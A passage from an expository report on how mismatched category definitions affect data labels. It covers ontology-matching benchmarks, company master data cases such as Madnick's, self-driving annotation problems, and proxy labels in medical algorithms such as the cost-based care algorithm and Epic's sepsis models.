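Most of the tracks score only equivalence. In 2025 the organisers added one called Beyond Equivalence, in which matchers also had to identify broader, narrower and overlapping categories. Half of its data comes from standard lists of product categories that companies use, such as GPC, UNSPSC, ETIM and eClass. These are the numbers of related pairs in four of the comparisons, with the highest F1 that any system reached:

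| Lists compared | Equivalent | One contains the other | Partial overlap | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 44.1% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 255 | 1,627 | 17,738 | 0.6% |
| eClass and GPC | 251 | 1,630 | 11,014 | 0.4% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 0.2% |

Only 1.3% of the related category pairs in GPC and UNSPSC, two product classification systems, are equivalent, and about 90% partly overlap. The overlap share is so large partly because one category can overlap with dozens of others but is usually equivalent to only one, so it doesn't mean that 90% of products fall in disputed categories. Still, a company merging the two systems will often find no exact counterpart for a category.

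Over all ten datasets in the track, the best average F1 was 19.3%. The organisers also used a more lenient measure, which compares the subcategories each match covers and gives credit for partial overlap. The best average on that measure was 19.6%. These results are little evidence of what current language models could do, since neither Agent-OM nor LogMapLLM took part. The five systems that took part are mostly variants of matchers built to find equivalent categories.

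### Experts who disagree with the reference

The scores are only as reliable as the reference alignments. For the conference track, three people originally decided which matches were right, and the organisers gave each accepted match a confidence of 1. In the earliest years, evaluators could mark a match "unclear", but the organisers dropped that option as the number of competing systems grew.

Cheatham and Hitzler (2014), in *Conference v2.0*, asked 13 people who knew both ontologies and academic conferences to review the list of matches. The review left out 141 matches that all 15 better systems of 2013 had found, because these were simple cases of identical names. For each of the other 168, the experts were shown both names and, in plain English, everything the ontologies stated about them. They then answered whether one "means the same thing" as the other.

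A majority of the 13 experts accepted only 106 of the 168 matches. The experts unanimously accepted 9, unanimously rejected none, and split seven to six on 40. Cheatham and Hitzler measured certainty as the gap between the percentages of yes and no votes, which averaged 43%. Coin tosses would have given an average of about 23%, so the experts agreed more than they would have by chance, but not much more.

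Individual experts had F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.95 against the official list of matches, while the best system of 2013 scored 0.74. Some of the gap between matching systems and a perfect score is therefore due to doubtful matches in the official list. The sample was not typical, though, since the researchers had removed the easy matches. The question was also vague, so an expert who said "participant" and "attendee" mean the same thing may only have meant that they are close enough for organising a conference. Asking which items belong to one category and not the other would have shown whether experts were applying a loose standard or understood the words differently.

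Cheatham and Hitzler then replaced each confidence of 1 with the share of experts who had accepted the match. When they counted only matches that at least half of the experts had accepted, the F1 of all 15 systems rose, because the list no longer contained many of the doubtful matches that the systems had missed. AML's F1, for example, rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

A second scoring method uses the confidences directly. If b is the share of experts who accept a match and s is the system's confidence in it, the match adds b · s to the true positives. If b is larger than s, the difference counts as a miss, and if s is larger, it counts as a false alarm. With b = 0.85 and s = 0.40, the system gets 0.34 of a true positive and 0.45 of a miss. The system YAM++ fell from first place to last under this method because it gave middling confidence even to matches between identical names.

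The organisers still publish scores of both kinds alongside the standard ones. In this version, when experts split evenly on whether two categories match, the match gets a confidence of about 0.5, which reflects their disagreement better than 1 would. But the same value could mean either that the experts were unsure or that half of them were certain the categories differ.

### Asking a language model or a crowd

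A developer can also have someone check the doubtful matches before using them. Lushnei and colleagues used language models for this. In each of their nine tests, LogMap flagged between about 260 and 2,600 doubtful matches, and a language model judged whether the two entries in each match meant the same thing.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct matches and 27% of the wrong ones on average. Its answers raised LogMap's average precision from 0.811 to 0.851 but lowered its recall slightly, so F1 rose only from 0.737 to 0.749. F1 fell in two of the nine tasks. The results were similar to those from a simulated expert with a 20% error rate. All the models were inexpensive and dated from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment cost less than $50 in total, so stronger models could probably do better.

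Even a perfect judge would be of limited help, because it can't approve matches that the program never proposes. In the 2025 contest, perfect answers raised LogMap's F1 in the anatomy track from 0.880 to 0.912. They raised ALIN's F1 in the conference track more, from 0.665 to 0.790, but when 30% of the answers were wrong, its F1 fell to 0.574, below its score without any help.

Crowd workers can also judge matches. Cheatham and Hitzler found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk agreed well with their experts. Qiang and colleagues built Crowd-OM to collect votes on every match that appears in either the reference or a system's output, but not both. It mixes in test questions with known answers and weights each person's vote by the share they get right. It then divides the weighted yes votes by the number of people, which makes it stricter than an ordinary majority. If ten people who each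 get 60% of the test questions right vote eight to two in favour, the score is 0.48, and the match fails at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

Qiang and colleagues tested the weighting on 100 simulated annotators. The simulation assumed that the reference alignments were correct, so it can't show whether a crowd would find mistakes in them, which is one of the intended uses. Annotators can answer only "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent", so two people who both know that the categories overlap by half might vote differently, and their votes would look like a disagreement about the categories.

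### What a forced match costs a trained model

Suppose category P contains 100 items, category Q contains 80, and 60 items belong to both. Together the categories cover 120 items, of which 40 belong only to P and 20 only to Q. A matcher marks the categories as equivalent, and a developer gives all 120 items the same label before training a model.

| Intended definition | Wrong labels | Share of the 120 items |
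|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 17% |
| Q | 40 | 33% |
| Only what P and Q share | 60 | 50% |

The errors under P and Q add up to 60, the number of contested cases. No other labelling of these items could lower this total, because of the earlier limit on satisfying two definitions at once.

Merging two separately labelled collections can introduce more errors, because the developer also keeps each source's negative labels. Suppose each source has labelled its own sample, with the same mix of items as above. The source using Q includes 20 items that P would exclude, and excludes 40 that P would include. If P is the intended definition, all 60 labels are wrong.

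A matcher's benchmark score doesn't show how many items fall in each part of the overlap between two categories. If a matcher pairs P and Q as equivalent, the match counts as fully correct when the reference alignment also lists them as equivalent. It counts as fully wrong when the reference lists a partial overlap, just as a match between "paper" and "person" would. Correspondences also count equally regardless of how many items they affect. An alignment with nine correct correspondences and one wrong one has a precision of 90%, whether the wrong one covers a single item or half of the training data. Because the scores measure only agreement with the reference, estimating the harm to a model would also require the item counts.

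### Merging label sets for training

Researchers who train models to interpret images often combine datasets with different categories, so they have measured the effect on the model more directly. *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets* (Zhao, 2020) explains that if one dataset labels faces and another doesn't, a model trained on both learns from the second that faces are background. The paper proposes to have a model guess the missing labels and to allow for mistakes in those guesses during training.

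Meletis and Dubbelman (2023), in *Training Semantic Segmentation on Heterogeneous Datasets*, worked on street scenes in which a model has to assign a category to every pixel. Labelling one image by hand can take 90 minutes, so they kept the original labels, arranged the categories of all the datasets in one hierarchy, and used the training penalty to handle conflicts between categories.

A simple example shows how this idea can avoid wrong labels. Suppose one dataset uses the label "vehicle" and another separates cars from trucks. If the model gives an object labelled "vehicle" a probability of 0.5 for car and 0.3 for truck, training can use a penalty of −log(0.5 + 0.3), which favours neither answer. For P and Q, the developer could create three categories: only P, both, and only Q. A label from P's source would then mean "only P or both", which is true of all 100 items.

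Meletis and Dubbelman report better accuracy on both the training datasets and datasets the network had not seen. Part of the gain presumably comes from having more images. Their method requires someone to know how the categories relate. They assume that the categories within each dataset don't overlap and that ambiguity within a dataset is negligible. For datasets with less detailed labels, they also require each category to be the same as, or narrower than, one in a fully labelled dataset, a condition that a partial overlap would break.

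Label transfer converts one dataset's labels to another dataset's conventions before training. Liao, Acuna and colleagues show in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (2024) that Cityscapes, Waymo and nuImages, three collections of street photographs, divide riders and their bicycles differently between "cyclist" and "bicycle". Each collection's labels are correct by its own conventions. The boxes around objects also differ, covering the whole object, including hidden parts, in nuImages but only what is visible in Waymo.

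The obvious way to learn the conversion would be to have images with both kinds of labels, but such images are rarely available. Liao and colleagues' method works around this in three steps:

1. A model learns from the source dataset to produce labels in the source's style.
2. It produces such labels for images in the target dataset, whose real labels are known. A second model learns to turn the imitation source labels into the real target labels.
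3. The second model converts the source dataset's own labels to the target's style.

The converted labels improved all three detectors that Liao and colleagues tested. Mean average precision rose by 2.7 points for YOLOv3, 1.68 for Deformable DETR and 1.2 for Faster-RCNN, across four transfers involving seven datasets. These gains come from converting both category names and boxes, so they don't show how much came from the categories alone. The method could fail where the two datasets' images differ greatly, because the imitation labels in the second step would be poor.

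*Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) reports larger gains with a related method, which it compares with other ways of using the extra data. Average precision rose by 4.2 points when the datasets differed in how finely they divided categories, and by 4.8 points when one dataset was much smaller than the other. Liao and colleagues used different datasets and comparisons, so the two sets of figures can't be used to rank the methods.

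*Mind the Gap*, a later version of that work, argues that a merged set of categories may not suit a developer who needs one particular set. Label transfer requires the developer to choose a target set, and therefore whose definition to use. If P is the target in the earlier example, converting Q's labels means removing the label from the 20 items that only Q includes and finding the 40 items that only P includes, which Q's annotators never marked.

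## Case reports from company databases

Companies had to merge categories from different sources long before they trained models on them. A company's sales, billing and support systems may each hold a list of customers, and these lists often give different totals, according to TDWI's *Master Data Management*, a guide from a training organisation for data professionals. Customers, products and suppliers are examples of master data, the shared records of an organisation's basic entities. Master data management tries to produce one agreed version of these records:

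1. The company collects the records from its separate systems.
2. A program decides which records refer to the same person or firm, a step called entity resolution. It compares names, addresses and phone numbers and gives each pair a confidence score. Fixed rules catch the obvious duplicates, machine learning handles less obvious ones, and people review the pairs with low confidence.
3. Someone settles conflicts between matched records, for example by deciding that the billing system's address takes priority.
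4. The company stores the result as the "golden record" and updates it as customers move and suppliers merge.

The third step can hide a difference in definitions. If two systems have different addresses for a customer, one address is probably out of date. But if the sales system lists someone on a free trial as a customer and the billing system doesn't, both may be right by their own definitions. A rule that the billing system always takes priority would impose its definition on the whole company, perhaps without anyone intending to.

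Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,500 records describe 1,200 people, of whom 900 pay and 300 are on a free trial. Within a year, 90 paying users and 240 trial users leave. The company has lost 10% of its customers by the billing department's definition, which counts only paying users, and 27.5% by the sales department's, which also counts trial users. Better entity resolution wouldn't narrow this gap, because everyone already agrees on who the 1,200 people are. The choice of definition would also affect a model that predicts which customers will leave, because it determines who is in the training data.

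### What an entity includes

Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT, has described many such cases. Madnick (2004), in *Improving Data Quality Through Effective Use of Data Semantics*, poses two questions that should have the same answer. MIT asks how much it bought from IBM this year, and IBM asks how much it sold to MIT. The answers often differ, for three reasons that he groups under the name "corporate householding":

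| Problem | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| One entity has several names | "MIT" and "Mass Inst of Tech" | The facts |
| It is unclear what the entity includes | MIT may or may not include Lincoln Laboratory | The purpose of the question |
| Some dealings go through other firms | MIT buys some IBM computers from local shops | The purpose of the question |

Entity resolution can match different names for the same organisation, but it doesn't determine which parts of the organisation to count. Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research centre that belongs to MIT but has its own site. Its budget was about $500 million, so including it would roughly double MIT's total. In Madnick's illustrative figures, MIT has 1,200 employees without the laboratory and 2,040 with it. Someone planning parking on the main campus would want the smaller number, while someone buying insurance for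 all employees might want the larger.

A company's boundary can also depend on which legal rule applies. Madnick, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Exemplifying Business Opportunities for Improving Data Quality From Corporate Household Research*, ask how many employees IBM has and list a dozen related names, including divisions, joint ventures and companies IBM bought and later sold. Under the American accounting rules they describe, IBM would normally include a company in its consolidated accounts if it owned more than half of it. Under the bankruptcy rules, owning 20% of the voting shares was enough to make two companies affiliates. A company in which IBM held 30% would therefore be an affiliate in a bankruptcy but would normally be left out of IBM's consolidated accounts.

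### Mergers and break-ups

A company's boundary can change while its name stays the same. The software company Lotus was independent in 1990 but belonged to IBM by 2000. Suppose IBM's own workforce fell from 100 to 95 over that decade while Lotus's grew from 10 to 12 (invented figures, in thousands). If each year's count uses IBM's actual boundary at the time, IBM grew by 7%, from 100 to 107, and a model trained on that series would learn that IBM was hiring, although the growth came from the acquisition. If Lotus counts in both years, the total shrank by about 3%, and if it counts in neither, it shrank by 5%.

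Madnick and Zhu (2005) give a similar example with real data on carbon dioxide emissions. The database records 24,055 units for Yugoslavia in 1991. For 1992 it lists five countries, one of which, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, was often called simply "Yugoslavia". That country emitted 12,202 units, so a researcher who matched the names would conclude that emissions had halved. But the five countries' figures add up to 24,341, so the region's emissions had barely changed.

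### Financial figures that disagree

A company's price-earnings ratio is its share price divided by its earnings per share, and investors often treat a low ratio as a sign of a bargain. Madnick looked up the ratio for the carmaker Daimler-Benz on four financial information services within minutes of each other and got 11.6, 5.57, 19.19 and 7.46. He says all four were correct. The services defined "earnings" differently, and one used only the latest quarter. Even a full year's earnings could mean the last four quarters, the last calendar year, the last fiscal year, or three past quarters plus an estimate for the current one. Some services had a glossary, but it defined the ratio only as price divided by earnings, with no indication of which earnings to use.

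Madnick imagines a trader who sees a ratio of 19.19 on one service and 5.57 on another the next day, and buys shares because they seem to have become cheap. He doesn't report that anyone did this. He also doesn't match each ratio to its definition, so readers can't check that the definitions explain the whole difference. Madnick and Zhu later give the same four ratios for DaimlerChrysler, the company formed by a merger, so there is some doubt about the details.

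An earlier case shows how hard it can be to find out how a source defines a measure. Madnick (1995), in *From VLDB to VMLDB (Very MANY Large Data Bases)*, compared two services' records for Honda. They agreed on profit and sales, but one listed return on equity as about 11% and the other as about 20%. Accountants can calculate return on equity in several ways that differ, for example, in how they treat unusual expenses.

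Madnick's team asked each company what its figure meant. Customer support staff referred them to a local data expert, who didn't know, so the team moved on to headquarters. One of the companies had bought some of its data from another firm and couldn't say how that firm had calculated it. Madnick concludes that both figures were correct in their own context. That is plausible but hard to confirm when a company doesn't know its own definition.

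### One definition for everyone

A company can respond by making every department use the same definition. It can then add totals across departments and train a model on pooled records whose labels follow one rule. Regulators may also require a single count. Madnick himself calls shared meanings a desirable goal.

The main difficulty is reaching agreement. In TDWI's *What is a Customer?* (2006), a consultant reports that clients typically groan at the question, and that most have either held endless meetings about it without reaching a conclusion or avoided it. This is one person's impression, but Madnick also thinks it is extremely difficult for any complex organisation to agree on a single set of meanings, because departments often have good reasons for their differences. For example, IBM's accountants and a bankruptcy lawyer can't use the same ownership threshold.

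A single definition works best when the existing ones differ by accident, for instance because two programmers made different guesses years ago. It fails when departments need different categories and keep using them under the official name. The company can often avoid this by giving each category its own name, such as "paying customer" and "registered user", so that both departments keep the category they need and nobody confuses the two.

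### Converting between definitions

The alternative is to let each source keep its own definition and convert the data whenever someone asks a question. Madnick and his colleagues built a system for this called Context Interchange. It needs a short shared list of general concepts such as "price", a description of what each source and each user means by them, and a conversion for each way the meanings can differ.

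Madnick and Zhu demonstrate it on a query for IBM's share price in Frankfurt between 20 December 1998 and 10 January 1999. The user wants dollars and American dates. The source gives prices in Deutschmarks until the end of 1998 and in euros afterwards, without stating the currency. The system answers the query in four steps:

1. It compares the two descriptions and finds that the currencies and date formats differ, and that the source's currency changed during the period.
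2. It splits the query into one for each currency.
3. It adds instructions to each part for looking up the day's exchange rate, multiplying the price by it and rewriting the date.
4. It runs both parts and combines the results.

| Date | Price in the source | Price the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1998 | 149.13 | $89.27 |
| 4 January 1999 | 75.05 | $88.61 |

The original numbers suggest that the price halved over the New Year, but in dollars it fell by less than 1%.

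The method saves work when there are many variants. If profit can be net or gross, in any of ten currencies, and in units, thousands or millions, there are 60 ways to state it. Converting directly from each one to every other would take 3,540 separate conversions. Context Interchange needs three, one each for the kind of profit, the currency and the scale, and combines them as needed. Adding another source requires only a new description, unless the source uses a variant that the existing conversions don't cover.

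Someone still has to write each description and keep it up to date. If nobody had recorded Frankfurt's change of currency, the system would have converted euros at the Deutschmark rate. And nobody could have written an accurate description of the resold Honda data.

Converting one definition of "customer" into another is harder than converting currencies, because no single rule works like an exchange rate, which applies to every price on a given day. To remove Lotus from IBM's headcount, the system needs Lotus's headcount, and to turn the sales department's customer list into billing's, it needs a record of who pays. Madnick, Wang and Xian extended the approach to deciding what an entity includes, using the consolidation of company accounts as their example. But if a source has stored only a total, no rule can divide it afterwards. Madnick's 1995 paper allows for such cases by classing some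 contexts as "incomparable".

Training labels often have this problem. If raters recorded only "toxic" or "not toxic", someone would have to reread the comments to apply a different definition. If they recorded separately whether each comment was rude and whether it was likely to drive people away, a program could apply a definition that requires both or one that requires either. The resulting labels might still differ from people's direct verdicts, as they did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments.

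### Matching product categories

Companies that exchange product data also have to match whole lists of categories. *MDMapper* (Liu, Grode and Hansen, 2024) describes a coaxial cable that passes from a manufacturer to a distributor and then to an online shop for musicians. The manufacturer and the distributor use different industry standards, ETIM and ECLASS, but both standards have a category for coaxial cables. The shop files the cable under "Speaker Cables". That category is based on how buyers use the cable, so it probably includes other kinds of cable and leaves out coaxial cables meant for televisions.

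Their program, MDMapper, compares category names and the attributes attached to each category, such as "Colour outer sheet" in ETIM and "Colour of coat" in ECLASS. It starts with pairs that are clearly each other's best match. Each accepted match rules out others that would contradict it, and the program searches nearby categories for more matches. It works out whether one category contains or overlaps another by checking which of their subcategories match.

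Liu, Hansen and Grode (2025), in *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025*, tested MDMapper on parts of ETIM and ECLASS with known matches. It reached an F1 of 0.623 using names and 0.700 when it also used attributes, compared with 0.486 for matching identical names. With attributes, almost all of its matches were right, but it found only 55% of those in the reference list. MDMapper also had the highest scores on product lists in OAEI's Beyond Equivalence track, though all but one of them were close to zero. Two of the three researchers work at Stibo Systems, which sells master data software.

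A matcher can still be useful to people who check its output. Smith, Mork and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Role of Schema Matching in Large Enterprises* that planners and managers in large organisations often use a matcher's results directly, whereas most research had treated matching as a first step towards transferring data automatically. A manager deciding whether to merge two databases may need only a rough idea of how much they overlap.

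### How much the cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that two databases can conflict without either containing a mistake. Cases can also show why nobody noticed the mismatch, for example because a glossary was too vague or a reseller didn't know the definition. They can't show how common such mismatches are. Madnick chose examples of a problem his own software was meant to solve, so they are probably clearer than most.

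The cases provide little evidence about the cost of conceptual mismatch. The trader's loss is imaginary, and the largest real loss that Madnick mentions came from a mismatch in units, not categories. NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor supplied figures in pounds of force and the navigators read them as newtons, an error that multiplying by a constant would have fixed.

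Peer-reviewed studies of master data projects could provide better evidence, but few exist, and most ask how organisations run the projects. Haug, Staskiewicz and Hvam (*Strategies for Master Data Management*, 2023) followed a project at an international hearing healthcare company over time. They compare the consequences of central and local control of the data, and note that researchers have paid little attention to the trade-offs. Vilminko-Heikkinen and Pekkola (*Master data management and its organizational implementation*, 2017) observed a public-sector project.

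It is very hard to find published measurements of how many records change category when a company changes its definition, or of how this affects a predictive model. The comparison of software defects under two labelling rules comes closest, since it applied both rules to the same code. A company could similarly apply two departments' definitions to the same customer records, train a model on each version, and test both models under both definitions.

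### Annotators of street scenes

Companies that develop self-driving cars have to define categories for the people who label their training images. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts about this work between October 2024 and April 2025. They came from four research institutes and six companies in Europe, including a carmaker, several of its suppliers and a company that labels data. Most of the 19 interviews lasted at least two hours.

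Unclear instructions were a frequent complaint. One researcher described guidelines that asked annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, and annotators interpreted it differently. It was also unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but annotators may not remember and apply everything in a very long document. An expert at the labelling company said that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand a task.

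Other problems came from categories that were too coarse, too fine or designed for somewhere else. One team used a list of categories from the United States that had no entry for trams. An annotator in a European city would have to call a tram a bus or a train, or leave it unlabelled, and two careful annotators could easily choose differently. In another example, the specification required annotators to mark a person's whole head, but they marked only the face.

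Carmakers' requirements pass through several suppliers before reaching annotators, and one researcher said they could arrive incomplete or altered. Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, and some told a machine-learning expert that knowing would help them do better. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, learning the purpose didn't significantly change how people described dogs or meals. Knowing the purpose might help more with driving data, because whether a pedestrian is relevant depends on what the car has to do.

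Saeeda and colleagues sorted the problems into 18 types and counted how often the experts mentioned each one. Among accuracy problems, the experts mentioned insufficient guidance most often, and among consistency problems, ambiguous instructions. They mentioned mismatched detail less often. These counts reflect what experts remember and worry about, which may differ from how many labels each problem affects. The researchers chose the experts deliberately, and they leave it to future studies to measure how each type of error affects a model.

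They call all 18 types "errors", but some are definitional mismatches. As an example of a wrong label, one engineer said that different people may call the same vehicle a car, a truck or a van. If the guidelines don't define the boundary between a van and a truck, checking the annotators' work more carefully won't show who is right. The company has to set that boundary before it can count anyone's label as a mistake.

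## Medical systems trained on a stand-in for the intended concept

Medical systems offer better evidence than company databases of the harm a mismatch causes, because researchers can compare the labels with patients' recorded health. Many of these labels are proxies, such as a patient's bills used in place of how much care the patient will need.

### Predicting costs instead of needs

American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the scores, inputs and training label of one widely used algorithm. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not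 their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at this hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the same score, Black patients were sicker but cost about the same:

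| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

A test against cost data would have found almost nothing wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The problem was the link between cost and illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to reaching care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. This difference isn't visible in average costs, which were higher for Black patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540) because they had more illnesses.

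To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict.

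### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, using the same method but a different label for each. They tested the models on patients they had kept out of training. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
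|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the label changed, so that change must be why the Black share of the top group nearly doubled. The algorithm's manufacturer also repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

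Doctors corrected little of the bias when they decided whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those in the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The study measured who would get a place but didn't track what happened to those who missed out, so it doesn't show how much illness the label caused. The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

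Cost was an understandable choice of label. Care programmes aim partly to save money, and an industry review also judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Cost would have been the right label for an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is hard to diagnose, and hospitals use several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They tested a model from Epic, which makes hospital record software, after training it on local patients using the Sepsis-3 definition.

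| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Tracking sepsis rates | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| SEP-1, from the Medicare agency | Judging the quality of hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

About two and a half times as many visits meet Sepsis-3 as meet SEP-1, so at least 3,466 visits count as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. The definitions also differ in more than strictness. More visits meet the CDC's definition than SEP-1 overall, but among patients whom the emergency department sent home, only 6 meet the CDC's definition while 44 meet SEP-1, so at least 38 of them had sepsis by SEP-1 but not by the CDC's definition.

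The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but had its highest AUC on SEP-1. SEP-1 requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fast heart rate, which may make its cases easier to recognise. As with enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a high AUC doesn't prove that a model uses the definition it was tested against.

The last column summarises precision across all cut-offs and ranks the definitions differently, with Sepsis-3 first. But like F1, this measure tends to be higher for definitions with more cases, and a random score would on average get a result equal to the share of visits that are cases. The model's result was about 8 times that of a random score for Sepsis-3, 6 times for the CDC's definition and 13 times for SEP-1.

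### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released an earlier version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the stays with an alert, 12% involved sepsis.

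In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes part of the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers counted patients who met the CDC's definition, or who had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours. Singh says Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, but he considers its definition imprecise and less useful to patients.

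A model trained on Epic's label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which is of little help to a clinician who has already recognised it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and kept the definition of sepsis fixed, changing only which predictions counted:

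| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model could therefore get credit for flagging patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. Some of the fall in its score is probably because less information is available early in a stay. But the comparison shows that a model's score can change a lot even when everyone agrees which patients had sepsis.

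Differences between hospitals also affect the score's accuracy. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the first version at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition at each, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That range is about as wide as the gap between Epic's own figures and the 2021 result. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

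The poor result in 2021 therefore can't be attributed to the billing-code label alone. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model's use of antibiotics as an input and its failure to generalise to new hospitals also contributed. Isolating the label's effect would require retraining the model with the same inputs and a different label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they studied cost as a label.

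### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from Sepsis-3 labels, uses a different kind of algorithm and adjusts to each hospital's patients. At the four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At a cut-off that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Because Epic changed several things at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much the new label helped. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

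The new label still depends on what clinicians do. To count as a case, a patient needs evidence of organ damage and a suspected infection, which hospitals infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians overlook a patient's sepsis and don't order these, the patient is recorded as not having it. A model that also misses the sepsis is scored as correct.

Alerts can also affect the labels. An alert may lead a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the patient may then be labeled a sepsis case even if their organ damage has another cause. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the second version. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

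### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that even perfectly accurate labels can miss what decision-makers want to know. Doctors often want to know what would happen if they chose a particular treatment, but records show only what happened under the treatments patients received.

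Tal's main example comes from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient had died. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, but another program trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors recognised that this pattern probably arose because they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

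Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose 20% of patients with both pneumonia and asthma would die under ordinary care, but only 5% die in intensive care. Other pneumonia patients receive ordinary care, and 10% die. The risk that a model learns is

P(death | patient) = Σ_c P(c | patient) · P(death | patient, c)

where c is the kind of care. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the model correctly learns a risk of 5% for them and 10% for the others. A hospital that used these predictions to send low-risk patients home would start with the people who most needed to stay.

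Researchers couldn't estimate the 20% from more data of the same kind, because no patient with asthma received ordinary care. If a tenth of these patients had, the recorded risk would be 6.5%, and researchers could try to estimate the 20% from that tenth. They would have to allow for the possibility that doctors had chosen the healthiest patients for ordinary care.

Tal calls this problem target specification bias and distinguishes it from two more familiar ones. One is data acquisition error, such as a clerk recording a survivor as dead. The other is proxy bias, where the label measures a different kind of thing from the target, such as cost instead of illness. In the pneumonia example, both the label and the target are deaths, but the target is deaths under equal care.

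The same problem would remain even if the care-programme algorithm predicted illness perfectly. Health systems want to help the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But a very sick patient may gain little from extra appointments, while a healthier one might avoid a hospital stay. To find the patients who would benefit most, the algorithm would have to predict how much difference the programme would make to each patient.

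### When a stand-in is good enough

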